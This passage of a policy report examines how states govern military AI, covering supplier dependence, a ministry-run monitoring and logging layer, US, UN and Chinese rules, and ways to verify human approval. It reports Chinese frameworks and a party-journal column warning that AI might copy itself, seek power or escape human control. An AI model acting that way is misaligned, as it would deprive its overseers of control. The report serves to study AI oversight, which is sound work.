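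Owning a model's weights does not explain its behaviour. CrowdStrike's researchers could run R1 themselves, yet they could only suggest possible reasons why a political subject made its code worse. The Pentagon had a model that the maker could neither change nor switch off, but it still feared limits that tests might not reveal. Retraining may not remove such limits, and interpretability tools can explain only part of what a network does. A frozen copy also keeps its faults until the state replaces it.

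Using several suppliers protects access best if they answer to different governments. If each of two companies has a 5% chance of cutting a ministry off in a given year, and those risks are independent, the ministry has a 0.25% chance of losing both. If three of those five percentage points come from the risk that a shared home government orders both companies to stop, the chance of losing both is about 3%, twelve times as high. Adding a Chinese supplier to an American one would lower that risk, but it would give a second foreign government a possible route into the ministry's work. Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes, so using two suppliers is only a limited check on errors.

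A state-run layer would sit between the officers and the models. It could work like this:

1. An officer sends a request, and the ministry's software records it.
2. The software removes details that the supplier does not need and chooses a model that the ministry has approved for the task.
3. It records the answer and the model's version, and blocks anything that breaks the ministry's rules.
4. For a sample of requests, it sends a second version with one detail changed, or asks another model.
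5. If a supplier withdraws or its answers get worse, the ministry switches to another model.

Claude Gov already has a small part of such a layer. It records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. A full layer would make it harder for a supplier to change its service unnoticed. It would also give investigators the records that Central Command lacked when Airwars asked whether AI had helped choose the target of a strike.

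The layer slows each request slightly, and an enemy who broke into it could read or alter everything that passed through. Removing names to protect secrets may also remove facts the model needs. If all the approved models are hosted abroad, the layer can record when they stop responding but cannot replace them. A ministry that can afford only one safeguard for urgent work would do better to keep a tested model, even an older one, on its own computers and have its officers practise with it.

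## What states require in law, policy and agreements

Most existing rules on military AI require testing, training and a person who answers for the result. Some also require people to understand the system, but this usually means knowing what it can do and where it fails. An officer can know this about a classifier of satellite images and still be unable to explain why it labelled one building as a barracks.

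### The American directive on weapons

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a policy from 2012. Designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon may select and attack targets by itself if senior officials have approved the weapon, usually once before development and again before soldiers receive it.

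The testing duties are demanding as written. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. People who want to replace explanation with testing would have to prove much the same thing. The armed forces must also write training and doctrine for the weapon, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls.

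Under the directive, designers should use technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Nearly any neural network meets this requirement if staff need only explain how it learned, but hardly any large network does if they must explain a particular output.

In *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, Kahn (2023) welcomed the revised directive because it made the rules clearer. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. These judgements are compatible, since the same weapons can still be approved under a clearer procedure.

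A bigger gap is that the directive covers weapons, while most of the systems in this report support decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would need a new definition. This could matter in cases like the Minab strike, where the school was on the target list, so even the most thorough tests of the missiles would have found nothing wrong.

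### What changed in Washington in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy under which the Pentagon should be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 covers AI across the security agencies, including decision-support systems. It requires their AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllability" means being able to monitor its operation and outcomes and correct them. Robustness includes performance outside the intended conditions.

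These terms come close to the four-part test of control. Steerability helps officials set the aim, reliability and robustness help them foresee behaviour, and controllability covers catching and correcting errors. The memorandum does not require an explanation of outputs, and an agency could in principle do without one. In practice, nobody can yet dependably shape the internal behaviour of a large model, so the requirement is more a goal than a standard a buyer could enforce today.

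The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to stop companies from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's approval. Fear that a company could do this was behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The memorandum gave officials 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a training curriculum. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's promises about civil liberties lip service. The memorandum binds agencies, but it gives no one outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

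Hegseth had 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and must review it every year after that. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published an update. The Senate's draft defence act for 2027 would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That provision could lead to better tests, but it does not address whether humans can explain what the systems do.

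Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and to have a person approve any AI-made change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### A declaration that covers more than weapons

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Under the declaration, people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limits and to reduce automation bias.

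This wording on understanding is the most useful in any of these texts, because it applies to the person who approves and covers every kind of military AI. It also describes what went wrong at Minab, where some staff misunderstood what Maven checked, even though their country had launched the declaration. But the declaration is not legally binding, and no one inspects whether its endorsers comply.

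### How explainability left the UN text

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts drafted "elements" for a possible agreement. The wording on understanding changed several times:

1. Under the group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects "are understood", through testing and training. Some participants in talks that January wanted earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability restored, Reaching Critical Will reported.
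2. The draft of July 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.
3. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept these terms but added clarifications. He also changed the duty to ensure understanding into a duty to ensure that the weapon "can be understood", because understanding is hard to ensure, according to a machine transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).
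4. The version that the group adopted less than two days later had lost all four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

The change in the third step matters because a rule that a weapon's limits must be understood requires someone to have learned them. If the limits only have to be understandable, a state could comply by filing a test report that nobody has read. In den Bosch had a point, since no government can guarantee what an officer knows, but it can test whether officers understand a weapon's limits.

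Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not tie either to this deletion. The American delegate had said the main remaining work was to separate existing law from everything else. Explainability is not an established term in the law of war, so a lawyer could object to it there and still want it in a weapons programme, and the Pentagon's own directive includes the word. The adopted text also dropped its references to design and development, when engineers could still choose a system that is easier to understand.

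### Limiting effects without an explanation

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war but cannot make it, has wanted a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends this wording as a way to put an older rule into practice. That rule, which is also in the December draft, forbids using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited".

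A state can limit effects without explaining anything. Suppose a group of drones attacks every vehicle that their classifier labels as a tank. If the area contains $N$ civilian vehicles and the classifier mislabels a share $f$ of them, the expected number of wrongful attacks is

$$W=fN$$

as long as the drones do not run out of warheads. With $f=1\%$ and 500 civilian vehicles, $W$ is 5. In a smaller area with only ten civilian vehicles, it is 0.1. If unfamiliar terrain raises $f$ to 20%, the figures become 100 and 2. A force that carries three warheads can make at most three such errors in either place.

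Limits on area, time and the number of attacks therefore give protection even if nobody understands the classifier, and the December draft listed all three. Anticipating the effects is harder, because the forecast of 0.1 holds only while $f$ stays at the value measured in tests. The Red Cross makes a strong case for predictability but a weaker one for explainability, which would mostly help engineers find out why $f$ had risen.

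The Red Cross also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This rule would reduce the need to understand how a system judges what people are using a bus or a building for. Images often don't show this, and the use can change quickly. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry commuters by the afternoon. Earlier drafts included the rule, but the July draft did not.

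### Two more years of talks

At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

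Russia led the opposition, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian. In September its delegate had said that existing law is enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States had proposed a five-year timetable for non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). WGCU lists France and Germany among the states that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

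For now, the only binding international rules are the older ones in the law of war, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The adopted UN elements would not cover Maven, Gospel or Lavender even if they were binding, because they concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention, and these systems pass their recommendations to people.

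### China's rules on loss of control

Chinese policy has focused more on AI escaping human control than on officials relying on AI advice they cannot explain. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a September 2024 safety framework, which China's internet regulator oversaw, did not rule out future AI copying itself, acquiring resources and seeking power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

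These frameworks guide regulators and companies. Under more specific guidelines on AI agents from May 2026, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". His words carry great political weight in China, but they don't set a standard for judging whether an agency has complied.

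Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a November column on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, goes further and warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might develop goals that threaten human survival. It also comes closer to the problem of opacity, arguing that traditional assessments struggle to forecast what advanced agents can do. It adds that military command systems shorten the time for decisions, so an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict.

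The column is not binding. Because the party controls the journal, the column is good evidence that the leadership is willing to allow public discussion of this danger, but it offers little evidence of how the Chinese army tests or approves its own systems. A model can also stay fully under control, in the sense used in these documents, and still give an officer a label that no one can explain.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

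The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is a political commitment without inspections, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. A president could decide to launch based entirely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles and still comply.

A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 security memorandum barred US agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. The ban has therefore apparently lapsed, though NSPM-11's classified annex may contain another. Separately, the defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

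The United States said during the November 2026 conference that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week, Antena 3 reports. China's own statements are less specific. Its delegate at a September meeting supported developing rules and finding a mandate by consensus but did not mention human control, according to a machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Xi's July remark was about AI in general. The American account is plausible, since Antena 3 counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But the two leaders may have raised the subject without agreeing on anything, so other states should not plan on a commitment until both governments publish the same wording.

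### The demands side by side

The table uses the UN draft of December 2025. The version that states adopted in September 2026 weakened its demand for understanding.

| Text | Understanding | Testing | Training | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Clear controls; technology that relevant staff can explain | Yes | Yes | Of most autonomous weapons, by senior officials | Auditable technology and data |
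| NSPM-11 | No | Yes | Yes | Commanders stay accountable | Monitoring |
| Political Declaration | Of capabilities and limits | Yes | Yes | Senior oversight of high-risk uses | Auditable documentation |
| UN draft, 2025 | Of capabilities, limits and effects | Yes | Yes | Human judgement and control, suited to the context | Reporting of incidents |
| Chinese agent guidelines | No | Developers must be able to detect faults | No | User keeps the final decision | No |
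| Biden–Xi statement | No | No | No | Human control of nuclear use | No |

### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can see whether a government has published a policy and whether it met a deadline. They can sometimes count a captured drone's warheads or find out where it struck, but they cannot see whether a person approved an attack. After a software update, a drone that used to wait for an operator may attack by itself, and it will look the same as before. The ban on blinding lasers that states agreed to in 1995 is easier to check, because an inspector can at least examine a laser.

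Test results and training records could be checked if governments shared them, but some have already ruled out sharing much. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record, before the experts adopted their text, that the text should not be read as requiring states to hand over source code or training data.

Logs are the most promising demand to verify, because a state can prove later that it has not altered them without revealing them now:

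1. The software records each attack, including the model's version, what the officer saw and who approved the attack.
2. It computes a short code from the record, which the state immediately gives to an outside body. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but any change to the record would produce a different code.
3. After an incident, or for a random sample, cleared inspectors read the record and recompute the code.

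If 5% of attacks lacked a recorded approval, a random sample of 60 attack records would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack. Sampling cannot show that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the officer who approved the attack understood what they were approving.

### Whether approval is enough

Supporters of approval rules can point out that law governs people, so a named officer who approves an attack can face questions, discipline or a trial however the software works. In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations thought terms such as explainability had no agreed meaning. A strict duty to explain every output would exclude nearly all large models, while a loose one would be easy to meet with fluent but unreliable explanations. On this view, a state should test the system, limit where it operates and make someone responsible for it.

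Critics reply that human approval is a safeguard only to the extent that the approver is able to refuse. Every review of the Minab target would have met a rule that required only a person's consent, and so would the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's targets. Experiments also suggest that people rely more on advice they cannot check.

Both sides have a good case because "understanding" a large network can mean knowing how it computed an answer, which no state can now require of its officers, or knowing when it tends to be wrong. States can require the second kind of understanding, and it would make officers' approval meaningful. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argues that understanding a weapon's effects also depends on explainability, but officers can learn much about those effects from practice with feedback.

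A ministry could test whether officers "sufficiently understand" a system. It would show each officer 40 past cases, half of which the system got wrong, and ask the officer to predict whether the system was right in each. With a pass mark of 28, fewer than one in 100 officers who guessed would pass. Officers would have to retake the test whenever the model changed significantly. If the Pentagon replaces its models within 30 days of each new release, it would have to test officers very often or update its models less often.
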